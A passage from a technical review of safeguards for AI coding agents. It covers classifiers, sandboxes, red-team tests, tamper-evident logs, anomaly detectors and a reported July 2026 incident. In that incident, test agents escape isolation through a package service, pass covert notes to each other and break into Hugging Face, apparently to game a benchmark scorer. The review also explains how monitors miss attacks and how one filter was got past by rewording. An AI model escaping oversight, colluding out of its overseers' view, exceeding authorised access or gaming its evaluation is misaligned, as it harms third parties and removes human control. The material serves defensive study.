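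With Caper in place of the classifier, harm fell from 62.7% to 6.9% of the dangerous tasks. On a broader benchmark of 682 tasks, it fell from 14.8% to 10.0%. In a separate setup outside Claude Code, Caper's model blocked 61.8% of the harmless twins without the report and only 1.0% with it. Here the sandbox both limits the damage and gives the model evidence that the command's text lacks.

Caper can't undo effects outside the container, so it has to cut off the network during the trial run. An attacker could also write code that detects the trial run and does nothing harmful until it is over, and the benchmarks contained no attacks of this kind.

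### People and the classifier on the same commands

In August 2026, Anthropic published a direct comparison between auto mode and human review. A research company recruited 1,053 paid testers for what they understood to be a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the company replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, and recorded whether the tester approved it.

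The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), while auto mode blocked 937 (89%). People blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

The study's testers worked in an artificial environment, where a mistake would do them no harm, and they might have been more careful with their own code. The dangerous commands were also meant to be obvious, so the classifier's 89% is weak evidence of how it would handle borderline cases such as those that Ji's team used. Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for the study, so it is unclear how many harmless commands the classifier would have blocked in the same sessions.

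Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model graded how serious any harm was and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. These figures support the experiment's result, but users chose their own mode, so differences in their work may explain part of the gap.

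These results are evidence against asking people to approve every command, but human confirmation may still be useful when it is rare. McKerchar recommends automatic approval for safe and frequent actions and human approval for rare and irreversible ones. Each human approval should also be valid only for the exact request, for example through a fingerprint check on the user's phone, so that an agent can't imitate or reuse it. This method is unsuitable for work that can't wait, because someone has to be available to answer.

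Claude Code can similarly require the user's approval for some actions. A user can write a rule that requires their approval before the agent uploads code, and the classifier can't override it. Auto mode in the terminal also prompts the user before the agent deletes certain critical directories, such as the user's home directory. If nobody answers within two minutes, Claude Code refuses the deletion and the agent continues with other work. Anthropic warns that this check can miss some deletion commands and doesn't replace a sandbox.

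### Tests with deliberate attacks

Anthropic also paid Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack auto mode. Apollo inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions and gave Anthropic some of the successful ones. Anthropic then changed the classifier, mainly by giving it more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Apollo tested it again, partly on attacks that Anthropic had never received. Of those unseen attacks, the classifier caught about half of the ones it had previously missed and missed about 2% of the ones it had previously caught. Across all the attacks, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%.

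Apollo Research's *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026) describes a problem that such improvements don't solve. Suppose an agent adds a line to a project that will later send out a password. Blocking the edit may stop a lot of harmless work, because the line does nothing yet, but a monitor that waits until the code runs may have only one chance to prevent the leak. Auto mode now checks for such changes when the agent commits or uploads them.

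In July 2026, another company, Trajectory Labs, ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each against three Claude models in auto mode. None of the 720 attempts against each model succeeded. This is weak evidence that auto mode stops prompt injection, because the attacks rarely succeeded without it. Their average success rate against Anthropic's latest models without auto mode was 0.09%, or about two in 2,160 attempts if that average covers the same three models.

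The same test shows more clearly what an automatic reviewer can add. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol ran in the coding agent Codex with full access, 19.03% of the attacks succeeded. With Codex's automatic reviewer switched on, the rate was 5.83%. OpenAI released a new version of the reviewer shortly before Anthropic published these figures, so the current rate may differ.

The attackers had optimised their scenarios against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, and had not adapted them to auto mode. Repeated runs of one scenario are also closely related, so the test provides at most 72 independent cases. Even with no successful attacks in 72 cases, as many as 4% of scenarios of this kind could be vulnerable.

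### The classifier is not a boundary

When auto mode came out, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) objected in *Auto mode for Claude Code* that protection based on AI is "non-deterministic by nature". He preferred a sandbox with fixed limits on files and network connections. One of auto mode's default rules allowed the agent to install software packages already listed in the project. That rule would not have blocked a package like LiteLLM, which attackers had compromised that same morning.

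After the August study, Willison (2026) accepted in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that auto mode was better than constant prompts. But it had let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and Willison wanted more independent tests of its resistance to prompt injection. Later that month, the security researcher Johann Rehberger got past auto mode in most runs of a few small trials. In some of them, the classifier then blocked the agent's attempt to stop the harmful program. Willison (2026) concluded in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that an agent that might attract an attacker is safe only in a sandbox.

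According to Crosley, Anthropic replied that auto mode is a convenience feature with a best-effort classifier and doesn't guarantee security. Anthropic considers the real boundary to be operating-system isolation combined with control of network traffic. Its documentation likewise describes the classifier as "a per-action control, not an isolation boundary". Anthropic also considers the built-in shell sandbox insufficient for fully unattended work. Running all of Claude Code inside a container or virtual machine would cover its file tools and outside connections as well.

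Rehberger found this reply hard to reconcile with Anthropic's publicity about an attack success rate of zero. Crosley thinks both can be true because the attack was not among the 72 scenarios, but also thinks Anthropic should never have marketed the figure as a property of the product.

A sandbox wouldn't replace the classifier. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent tried to kill processes across about 2,000 containers and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of chips. Auto mode stopped it. If the agent needed access to that cluster for its work, a network limit would have let the commands through. In another, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode stopped this too, but a network limit could have done the same.

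The two layers also depend on each other in a newer version of Claude Code. In auto mode, when a sandboxed command needs the network, the agent names the servers to connect to. The classifier reviews them together with the command, and if it approves, the sandbox opens those connections for that command only. This saves the user a prompt and is much narrower than permanent access. But it means that a model's mistake can widen the sandbox's limits. That would violate NVIDIA's principle that signals of risk may only reduce an agent's authority.

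For high-stakes changes to production systems, Anthropic still advises users to review the agent's actions themselves. The August study suggests that this helps only if the user reviews few actions and takes time over each one. The testers approved more than four out of five dangerous commands even early in a session, when they had seen few prompts.

### Why miss rates do not simply multiply

Suppose one safeguard misses 20% of harmful actions and a second misses 17%, and either of them can block an action. Multiplying the two rates suggests that only 3.4% get past both. The calculation is:

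```
missed by both  =  missed by the second  ×  share of those that the first also misses

independent failures:    0.17 × 0.20 = 0.034
fully shared failures:   0.17 × 1.00 = 0.17
```

Out of 1,000 harmful actions, the second safeguard misses 170. If the two safeguards fail independently, the first misses 20% of those 170, and 34 (3.4%) get through. If the first also misses every action the second misses, all 170 get through and the first adds nothing. Fewer than 34 get through if the first catches more than 80% of the actions the second misses.

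Adding a second safeguard usually increases the number of harmless actions blocked, and can't reduce it, because either safeguard can block an action on its own. The two stages of Anthropic's classifier avoid this because Claude Code blocks an action only if both stages flag it, but this also means the second stage can't catch harmful actions that the first missed.

The August study provides data to check the assumption of independence. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and the testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. Of the 1,053 commands, 110 got past both, compared with about 100 if the failures had been independent. The testers blocked 14.6% of the commands that auto mode also blocked, but only 5.2% of those it missed. Adding a tired reviewer to auto mode would therefore have reduced its miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%.

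Automatic reviewers that receive the same information are likely to share failures. If the harm doesn't appear in the text, a second model that reads the same text will probably miss it too. On the tasks with hidden harm that Wu's team built, harm occurred in 69.6% of the dangerous tasks with CARE and 67.6% with Qwen3Guard, two other systems that judge only text, compared with 62.7% with auto mode.

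Anthropic tried to design its layers so that they would not miss the same attacks. The injection probe examines what the agent reads, while the classifier examines what the agent does and never receives the text that misled the agent. An attack has to get past both, which Anthropic considers much harder than getting past either alone. Anthropic does not report how often attacks get past both.

A sandbox and a classifier should fail together less often than two classifiers would, because the sandbox's limits don't depend on how anyone interprets a command. If the classifier labels data theft as a routine upload, the sandbox can still block the connection. But in Claude Code, sandboxed commands can write to the project directory, and most edits there skip the classifier. A harmful edit to a project file can therefore get past both layers, whatever their separate miss rates. Version control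 can reverse the edit if someone notices it before the code runs.

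## Logs and anomaly detection: Google's Agent Anomaly Detection

In September 2026, Google opened a private preview of Agent Anomaly Detection, a service that searches agents' traces for suspicious behaviour and reports its findings to a security team. The service runs alongside the agent, so it causes no delay but can't block actions. It can detect only behaviour recorded in the traces.

### What a trace must contain

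Suppose the bill-paying assistant has sent $480 to the wrong account. A log entry with only the date and the amount doesn't show whether the owner approved the payment, or whether the account number came from the supplier register or the invoice. Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026), in *Agent Flight Recorder*, propose recording eight things about every action:

- the tool call that the model proposed, with its arguments
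- the rules that checked the call, their version and their verdicts
- any human approval, including who gave it and what prompt they saw
- the command that actually ran
- its effects, such as a changed file or an error
- the documents and earlier tool results that the agent had used
- the versions of the agent's software and tools
- the agent that delegated the task, if there was one

Log designers can easily leave out the arguments. Zhao (2026) points out in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that a draft internet standard for agent authorisation has seven minimum audit fields, which include the requested action but not details such as the recipient. A log that met this minimum could record the assistant's payment without the account number.

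Designers disagree about whether to log the model's reasoning. Bindschaedler's team leaves it out because its form varies between models, it may contain private information, and some providers may forbid customers from logging it. *AgentTrace* (2026) records excerpts of the agent's plans and reflections. These could help an investigator understand a mistake, but a compromised agent may give false reasons to hide what it is doing.

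Separate fields also make a log easier to search. In one *Agent Flight Recorder* test, researchers searched a log of simulated incidents for decisions made by safeguards. Every result from searching by field was relevant, compared with 1.3% of the results from a plain text search.

### Detecting changes to the record

An agent that writes its own transcript can also rewrite it, as the tests of three coding agents showed. A separate program should therefore write the log to storage that the agent can't alter. According to *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a cybersecurity centre at NIST, the US standards agency, has called for logs that resist tampering by agents.

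A hash chain makes tampering visible. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint, and even a small change to the text produces a different one. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a log in which the fingerprint of each entry also depends on the one before:

```
hash of entry n = SHA-256(hash of entry n-1, the number n, content of entry n)
```

Suppose entry 42 records the payment to the fraudster's account, and an intruder changes the account number to the printer's. The content no longer matches the hash stored with entry 42. If the intruder replaces that hash too, it no longer matches the copy in entry 43, and the same problem repeats with each entry to the end of the log. A program that recalculates the chain from the beginning will find the first break.

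An intruder who can rewrite the whole log can recalculate all the hashes and leave no break in the chain. Operators can guard against this by regularly copying the latest hash somewhere the intruder can't change it. Any later change to the entries it covers will produce a hash that differs from the saved one. Bindschaedler and colleagues save theirs on a public blockchain, which costs about $2.30 per 100,000 events. They recommend the blockchain for disputes between organisations that haven't agreed on a neutral record-keeper. They consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient for a company's internal audits.

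A hash chain protects entries only after the recording program has written them. An intruder who controls that program can add false entries with valid hashes, or record nothing. Zhao therefore recommends comparing the agent's log with records that other systems write. In a constructed example, a firm claims that a person approves every external e-mail. For one message, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its chat window, but the approval server has no record of an approval, and the mail gateway's log shows that the message went out. The firm's claim is false, and the agent's log alone would not have revealed this. For the bill-paying assistant, the bank statement could serve as the independent record and reveal any payment missing from the log.

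The EU's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically. The requirement takes effect in December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, and in August 2028 for certain regulated products. Zhao notes that the Act's article on logging does not specify which records would settle a particular claim about a system.

### What logging costs

The hashing takes little time or storage. *Agent Flight Recorder* adds about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, or roughly half a gigabyte per million events. The prompts, documents and tool results will usually take up far more space.

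Logs are also the main privacy problem. The assistant's trace contains the owner's e-mails and the suppliers' bank details, so keeping it creates a second store of sensitive data. To use Google's detector, customers must record the text of prompts and responses and give the service permission to read it, according to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*.

Encryption can limit who reads which events in a log. In the design by Bindschaedler and colleagues, each event has its own key, so an auditor investigating three events out of a thousand receives three keys. The log's owner still holds a master secret, and a court could compel the owner to hand over keys that open a whole batch of events.

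Companies may also have to delete personal data, which seems to conflict with keeping a log that nobody may change. *aiAuthZ* solves this by calculating its chain from fingerprints of the private content instead of the content itself, so the chain remains valid when the operator erases an old e-mail. If an invoice were erased, an investigator could still establish that the assistant made a payment, but could no longer check the invoice for a planted instruction.

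### How Google's detector works

Google's service analyses agents built with its own development kit and running on its own platform. According to Google Cloud, the analysis has three layers:

1. Statistical methods and small machine-learning models scan the traffic for outliers.
2. A language model examines the flagged sessions, decides whether they contain a threat and explains its verdict.
3. A more detailed analysis goes through the individual tool calls and their parameters.

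The findings appear in Google's Security Command Center, where a company's security staff also handle other alerts. Each finding has a severity level, a confidence score between 0 and 1, a plain-language explanation and recommended actions.

*Google's new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an example from Google in which an agent has a tool that lists a company's inventory. A user asks to see 100 items at a time, and the agent keeps calling the tool with a new starting point until it has retrieved the entire catalogue. The agent may produce no errors and break no explicit rule, because each call is permissible by itself. A detector that analyses the whole session can detect that the calls together copied the entire catalogue.

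A policy engine that counts could handle part of this, for example by refusing to list more than 1,000 items per session. But that limit would stop an employee who needs the full catalogue for a stocktake, and a patient thief could spread the copying over many sessions. A language model can take the user's apparent purpose into account, although a thief can also claim to be doing a stocktake.

Google offers a separate service for known types of attack. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Introduces Unique AI Agent Identities in New Gemini Enterprise Platform*, it checks for reverse shells and connections to addresses that Google already knows are malicious. Google Cloud's *Agent Platform Threat Detection overview* also lists commands that search for passwords or private keys. None of these signs appears in the inventory example, where the agent uses only its proper tool.

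The anomaly detector does not cover every agent. Agents that do not meet its technical requirements, for instance because someone has switched off tracing, are missing from its list, so a security team that relied on the list could overlook them.

Google's documentation gives no error rates for the detector as a whole. The one published result concerns an addition from December 2026 that looks for wasted tokens, the small pieces of text by which providers charge for AI use. Pogorelec (2026), in *Google previews a tool to catch AI assistants running up your bills*, reports that Google tested the addition on simulated reviews of legal documents. With it, Google caught 76% of the sessions designed to run up costs, up from 29%, with no additional false alarms on demanding but legitimate work. The result does not show how many false alarms the service already raised, and it provides little evidence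 about how well the service detects theft or sabotage, which may not waste tokens.

These checks run about two minutes behind the conversation. In that time, the agent keeps working and could copy a large catalogue. The security team might still prevent further copying if someone reads the alert and acts on it. Alerts did not stop OpenAI's models from breaking into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026.

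### Rare attacks and false alarms

The security team also has to find the real alert among the false ones. Stefan Axelsson described this problem for computer intrusions in 2000, and *Living-off-the-Land Abuse Detection Using Natural Language Processing and Supervised Learning* (2022) repeats his medical example. In it, a disease affects one person in 10,000, and a test wrongly flags 1% of healthy people. Among 10,000 people, the test flags about 100 who are healthy and at most one who is ill. People tend to notice the low error rate and forget how rare the disease is, which is called the base-rate fallacy.

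Agents produce many more harmless actions than harmful ones. Suppose a company's agents take 1,000,000 actions, of which 10 are harmful, and a detector catches 90% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

```
true alarms:                    10 × 0.90      =      9
false alarms:                   999,990 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000
share of alarms that are true:  9 / 10,009     ≈  0.09%
```

The security team would have to review about 1,100 alarms to find each real one. At five minutes per alarm, reviewing every alarm would take more than 800 hours. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector could flag only about one harmless action in 110,000. *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that most machine-learning detectors flagged about one harmless event in a hundred, and only a few flagged about one in a thousand. Even the 0.4% false-positive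 rate that Anthropic measured for Claude Code's classifier would produce 4,000 false alarms.

Fixed rules can reduce the number of false alarms. If rules clear 95% of the actions as safe, the detector has to check only the remaining 50,000 and raises about 500 false alarms. If all 10 harmful actions are among those 50,000, it still catches 9 of them, so about one alarm in 57 is real.

This calculation rests on two favourable assumptions. The first is that the detector is as likely to flag the cleared actions as the others. In practice, rules tend to clear the simplest actions, which the detector would seldom have flagged, so more than 500 false alarms would probably remain. The second is that the rules never clear a harmful action. A rule that treats all reading as safe would clear every call in Google's inventory example, and the detector would never examine them.

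Google's language model is another way to reduce false alarms, since it reviews what the statistical pass flags. If it dismissed 98% of the 10,000 false alarms and one of the 9 true ones, the security team would receive 200 false alarms and 8 true ones. Like the second stage of Claude Code's classifier, the model can't catch anything the first stage missed.

*Living-off-the-Land* describes a detector for malicious commands that produced more false positives than expected. The paper still advises against tuning such a detector too far, because it would then miss more attacks, and recommends having human analysts sort through the alarms instead. That is reasonable if the analysts can keep up.

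### Unusual behaviour and changing baselines

An anomaly detector can also be right that an action is unusual and still raise a false alarm. Sommer and Paxson made this point about computer networks in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). Ordinary network traffic varies so much that harmless oddities are common, but operators need to know which oddities are attacks. A harmful action can also look entirely normal, such as a $480 payment to a fraudster who poses as the printer.

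*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) measured this difference with attacks that change an agent's own stored files. Detectors that broadly monitor file changes or unfamiliar patterns of system calls caught most or all of the attacks, but they also raised alarms when agents changed these files in normal work. One detector, STIDE, flagged 26 of 28 harmless control cases. Narrower detectors raised fewer false alarms but covered fewer types of attack.

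Normal behaviour also changes over time, which is known as drift. If the owner gives the assistant a newer model or a new tool, a detector trained on last year's traces may flag much of its ordinary work. Training the detector on recent traces solves this, but also lets an attacker change what the detector treats as normal.

Suppose a detector flags any week in which an agent reads more than 1.5 times as many customer records as the week before. The agent normally reads 100. An attacker who controls the agent increases the number by 40% each week. After ten weeks, the agent is reading about 2,900 records a week, and the detector has never raised an alarm. A fixed limit of 500 would have stopped the attacker at the fifth increase. The company could also compare each week with an older baseline that a person has reviewed, though this would cause more false alarms when the business grows.

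### ProbGuard: estimating the risk of an unsafe state

A detector can avoid treating unusual behaviour as harmful if people first define the harm. In *ProbGuard* (Wang and Wei, 2025), experts describe an unsafe state, and *ProbGuard* then uses past traces to estimate how likely the agent is to reach it. The main example is a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on.

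ProbGuard reduces each moment to a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the robot is in the kitchen. Each combination of facts is a state. ProbGuard counts how often the robot went from one state to another in the recorded runs. These counts give a Markov chain, a model in which the chance of each next state depends only on the current state.

For a small example with invented numbers, take 76 runs in which the robot starts cooking. Because it sometimes leaves and comes back, the traces contain 100 occasions on which it was in the kitchen with the stove on:

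```
in the kitchen, stove on       → finishes and turns the stove off   70 of 100
                               → leaves the kitchen                 30 of 100

out of the kitchen, stove on   → returns within ten minutes         24 of 30
                               → stays away too long (unsafe)        6 of 30
```

Let K be the probability that the robot stays safe if it is now in the kitchen, and L the probability if it has just left. From the kitchen, it either finishes safely or leaves. Once outside, it can stay safe only by returning:

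```
K = 0.70 + 0.30 × L
L = 0.80 × K

K = 0.70 / (1 - 0.30 × 0.80) ≈ 0.92
L = 0.80 × 0.92              ≈ 0.74
```

ProbGuard intervenes when the probability of staying safe falls below a threshold. With a threshold of 0.9, it would intervene as soon as the robot left the kitchen, but with 0.7 it would do nothing until the ten minutes were over. The real system also adds one to the count of every possible transition, so that it doesn't treat a step missing from the traces as impossible.

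An intervention can either stop the agent or add a warning to its prompt and let it reconsider. Wang and Wei tested both on simulated household tasks, with a small OpenAI model controlling the robot:

| Intervention | Unsafe behaviour | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop if the probability of staying safe is below 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop below 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
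| Stop below 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop below 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn below 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

The strictest setting prevented almost all unsafe behaviour, but the robot completed only about one task in ten. Warnings were a better compromise because the robot could turn off the stove and continue. But they work only if the model acts on them, so they would offer little protection against an agent that is following an attacker's instructions.

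Wang and Wei also applied ProbGuard to Apollo, a self-driving system that does not use a language model. It predicted the violation in all seven scenarios, up to 38.66 seconds ahead. But at 0.7, the threshold that produced the 38.66-second warning, it also raised an alarm on every safe drive. At 0.5, the false positive rate was 75%. The false alarms stopped only at 0.3, where warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead, the shortest of them too late to be of use to a driver.

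The estimates also rest on only 30 traces per task or scenario. Wang and Wei calculate that they would need at least 185 traces for driving, and between 530 and 100,000 for household tasks, to formally guarantee that an estimated probability is probably within ten percentage points of the true one.

Even with enough traces, the chain may omit something important. If its states don't record whether an office agent has read a confidential file, it will give the same estimate for sending an e-mail whether or not the agent has read the file. An injected instruction could also make the agent behave unlike any of the recorded runs. ProbGuard does not update its chain while the agent works, so an attacker can't gradually change it, but the estimates can become outdated.

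### Rules that choose what a model reviews

A language model can consider more of the context than such a chain, but having it review every action is expensive. Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026), in *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, put a deterministic gate in front of the model. The gate's rules flag risky actions and sequences, such as reading sensitive data and then sending something out. If a rule matches, the model examines the preceding trace before the action runs and can have it blocked. Unlike Google's detector, this system can prevent harm, but the agent has to wait for the model's review.

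The gate applies fixed rules once the agent is running, but a model writes them beforehand. It starts with one broad rule and revises the rules and the auditor's instructions after seeing which harmful runs the system missed and which harmless ones it flagged. The researchers keep a revision only if it improves this score:

```
score = detection rate - false positive rate - 0.1 × (audit cost / original audit cost)
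```

They tested the result on 149 recorded runs of workplace tasks, 81 of them harmful:

| Method | Harmful runs detected | Harmless runs flagged | Audits per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model audits every action | 81.5% | 11.8% | 8.15 |
| Gate before tuning | 37.0% | 13.2% | 6.64 |
| Gate after tuning | 72.8% | 5.9% | 2.33 |

The tuned gate cut audits by 71% and halved false alarms, but missed more harmful runs. The original gate sent most actions to the auditor and still caught only 37% of harmful runs, so the auditor's improved instructions probably explain much of the gain from tuning.

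The false positive rate is uncertain. The 5.9% figure comes from flagging 4 of 68 harmless runs. On a separate validation set, the tuned system flagged 8 of 33, or 24.2%, twice as many as before tuning. Some of those runs contained several actions that the auditor rated mildly suspicious, and three such ratings are enough to flag a run. Even at 5.9%, if one run in a thousand were harmful, the system would raise about 80 false alarms for each harmful run it caught.

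The auditor was Claude Sonnet 5.5, and Anthropic's safety filter sometimes refused to process traces with harmful content. The researchers counted each refusal as a detection, and 14 of the tuned system's 59 detections depended on this. Without them, the detection rate could be as low as 55.6%. In one case, the filter blocked a task to take screenshots "silently", but allowed it once the researchers removed that word. Treating a refusal as an alarm is the safer choice, but a change to the provider's filter could then change how well the monitor works.

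Auditing every action caught ten harmful runs that the tuned system missed. In five, the gate skipped the decisive action. Two of these actions were browser clicks, which the trace recorded by element number without the button's text, so no rule could identify what the agent had clicked. A more complete trace might have let the gate catch them. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker can't alter the trace, which they keep in a separate environment for that reason.

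### Kairos: holding effects until the evidence is in

Sometimes the evidence that an action is harmful appears only after the agent has taken it. A monitor that must allow or refuse each action immediately will either block useful work or let some attacks through. *Kairos* adds the option of holding an action's effect while the agent continues, as a database can prepare a set of changes and make them permanent only at the end.

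In the main example, an agent is setting up a software project for Alice and reads a guide written by Eve, an attacker:

1. The guide tells the agent to install a hook, a small script that runs whenever someone commits a change to the code. Many projects use such hooks, so the policy neither allows nor forbids it. Kairos puts the hook in a temporary copy of the files, which the agent can use as if it were the real one.
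2. The agent commits a change and the hook runs. It tries to send Alice's private key to an outside server, which the policy forbids. Kairos blocks the transfer.
3. A language model or a person reviews the held hook together with this new evidence and discards it. Alice's real files never contain the hook.

Tether also runs commands provisionally, but it decides after each command, so it would have to accept or reject the hook before the hook had done anything suspicious. The extra time also avoids one of the limits Schneider found for monitors. According to *Kairos*, a monitor that can withhold an effect and release it later can enforce strictly more policies than one that can only allow a step or end the run.

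Kairos can hold file changes in a temporary copy. It can also hold an outgoing request and give the agent a stand-in reply, if the agent needs only confirmation that the request succeeded. If the agent needs the actual answer, as with a web search, Kairos has to decide whether to allow the request before sending it. Kairos can't recall a request once it has reached another party, so rollback covers only what Kairos still holds.

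On AgentDojo, Kairos reduced the attack success rate from 47.0% to 2.7%. Without an attack, the agent completed 85.1% of its tasks, about as many as without any defence. When the researchers had Kairos refuse everything the policy did not clearly allow, the agent completed only 42.7%, and the attack success rate hardly changed. The reviewing model therefore roughly doubled task completion without measurably weakening security. Kairos adds about two milliseconds to each file operation or request, not counting the reviewing model's time.

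The reviewer reads untrusted content, so a planted instruction may mislead it. It decides only on the effects that the policy leaves open, so it can't release anything that the policy forbids. Kairos also assumes that the agent doesn't deliberately disguise data to hide where it came from. If the agent does, every effect still has to pass the monitor, but the monitor may release one that it should have refused.

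Holding effects could also make slower detectors more useful. If the bill-paying system held every payment for five minutes, a detector running two minutes behind could still stop the incorrect one before it went out. The delay would not help with Google's inventory example, where the catalogue leaves the company in the agent's replies to the user, because Kairos treats the user as trusted and doesn't hold those replies.

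## The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident: isolation failed and alerts did not stop it

A detector that can't block actions helps only if somebody responds to its alerts in time. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff had noticed related activity three times in the weeks before. In August, OpenAI published a technical report on what the agents did, what its staff noticed and how they responded.

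### The intended boundary

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a benchmark that tests whether a model can attack software. In each of its 898 tasks, the agent has to exploit a specified weakness in a target program and retrieve hidden text called a flag. OpenAI wanted to measure the models' full ability, so it switched off the classifiers that stop its public products from helping with dangerous cyber work. It also left out the system prompt and the automatic reviewer it uses in Codex. Most of the agents that later attacked Hugging Face ran on an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. A few ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

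Without these adaptive defences, OpenAI relied on isolation, backed by ordinary security monitoring. Each run had its own container, and separate controls limited what the container could reach on the network. The ExploitGym agents had no direct internet access, and OpenAI intended to prevent contact between agents in different runs. In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) called the environment "highly isolated".

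But the agents needed to install software packages, which normally come from public websites. OpenAI therefore ran its own copy of Artifactory, a package service from JFrog, inside the research environment. When an agent requested a package, Artifactory fetched it from the internet and kept a copy for the next agent. Many workloads used the same login for this service. The boundary therefore had an exception, because agents in many different runs could reach a service that had internet access.

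### The path through the package service

The agents found ways to make Artifactory send requests to outside addresses on their behalf. Artifactory became a confused deputy, like the shared agent that a junior employee could misuse in Microsoft's example. The network rules still blocked connections from the containers, but they had to allow Artifactory's.

The weakness was clearest on 9 July, when one agent gained full control of the virtual machine that hosted its sandbox and tried to connect to the internet. OpenAI's network controls blocked the connection, but the agent then reached the internet through Artifactory.

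Artifactory also let the agents communicate, because anything one agent stored there could be visible to others. Agents began to leave each other notes, first in files and later in the names of folders. Three researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, studied these notes at OpenAI's offices. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

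On 10 July, an agent found login tokens that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public, and shared them on the board. Agents combined these tokens with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run commands on 41 of its servers and copy four private code repositories. They had administrator-level control in several clusters less than 13 hours after a first command on one server.

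OpenAI describes the agents as searching for the answers to their tasks, but the outside researchers, Wijk and colleagues, think most were trying to find out how the benchmark's scoring program worked. Many agents had already worked out their flags by a shortcut but expected the scorer to reject them for that reason. OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how a flag was obtained, so these agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks.

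### How a blocked task led to a search for gaps

The behaviour had begun in training. On 8 May, OpenAI unintentionally gave an agent an impossible spreadsheet task, which required files from Google Drive although the agent had no internet access. The agent kept looking for a solution and tried to reach the internet through Artifactory, but failed. Four days later, another agent needed a missing file and left a note in Artifactory asking for it.

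A refusal can help an agent find a permitted way to finish a task, as it did in FORGE's airline trials. In this incident there was no permitted way, and training sometimes rewarded agents for finding a forbidden one. In one training task, an agent was supposed to recreate a hidden program but copied it instead, and received a positive score. OpenAI later found that this kind of probing increased during a training run that contributed to the research model.

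ExploitGym created the same situation on a larger scale. It included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had solved, some of which are probably impossible. These tasks make up 22% of the benchmark but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

The agents' own judgement provided little protection. Many wrote in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task, and one wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Wijk and colleagues found an agent that recognised the attack as malicious and did not take part. But of the agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in.

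### What OpenAI noticed, and when

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through Artifactory | Around this time, an internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Gained administrator access to Artifactory and scanned the network | A monitoring tool raised an alert; on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
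| 4–5 July | Overloaded Artifactory until it failed | After another alert, responders found the break-in, took the service offline and revoked credentials |
| 6–7 July | Tried to reach outside addresses and failed | Engineers brought a rebuilt Artifactory online, and cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July |
| 8–10 July | Reached the internet again, started a new message board and found Hugging Face tokens | OpenAI reports no alert |
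| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face and spread through its systems | OpenAI reports no alert |
| 19 July | Took over parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders began to stop the runs five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | | Responders connected the activity to the Hugging Face break-in |

OpenAI's defences failed to prevent the agents from reaching the internet. In May and June, people noticed that something was wrong but didn't stop the work, which is harder to explain.

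According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the information from late May did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage, so they did not know about the message board or how much the contact between agents mattered.

On 27 June, the responders traced the network scan to an ExploitGym run and worked out that its agents were using Artifactory as a message board and a route to other systems. They still concluded that the run could continue. OpenAI doesn't explain why, and *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (Mowshowitz, 2026) criticises the technical report for including essentially none of the OpenAI employees' reasoning. The staff may have expected agents in a hacking test to scan networks, trusted the outer boundary to hold, or been unsure whether they had the authority to end someone else's experiment.

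The response on 5 and 6 July was much stronger. OpenAI removed the shared login from new workloads, blocked the weak points it knew of and limited the requests agents could send to Artifactory. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses failed. But agents reached the internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, within a day or so of the restart.

They used a different flaw and soon had a new message board as well. The rebuild had cleared the old board, but the research model had trained while the board and the path to the internet existed. Deleting the messages could not remove what the model had learned from using them.

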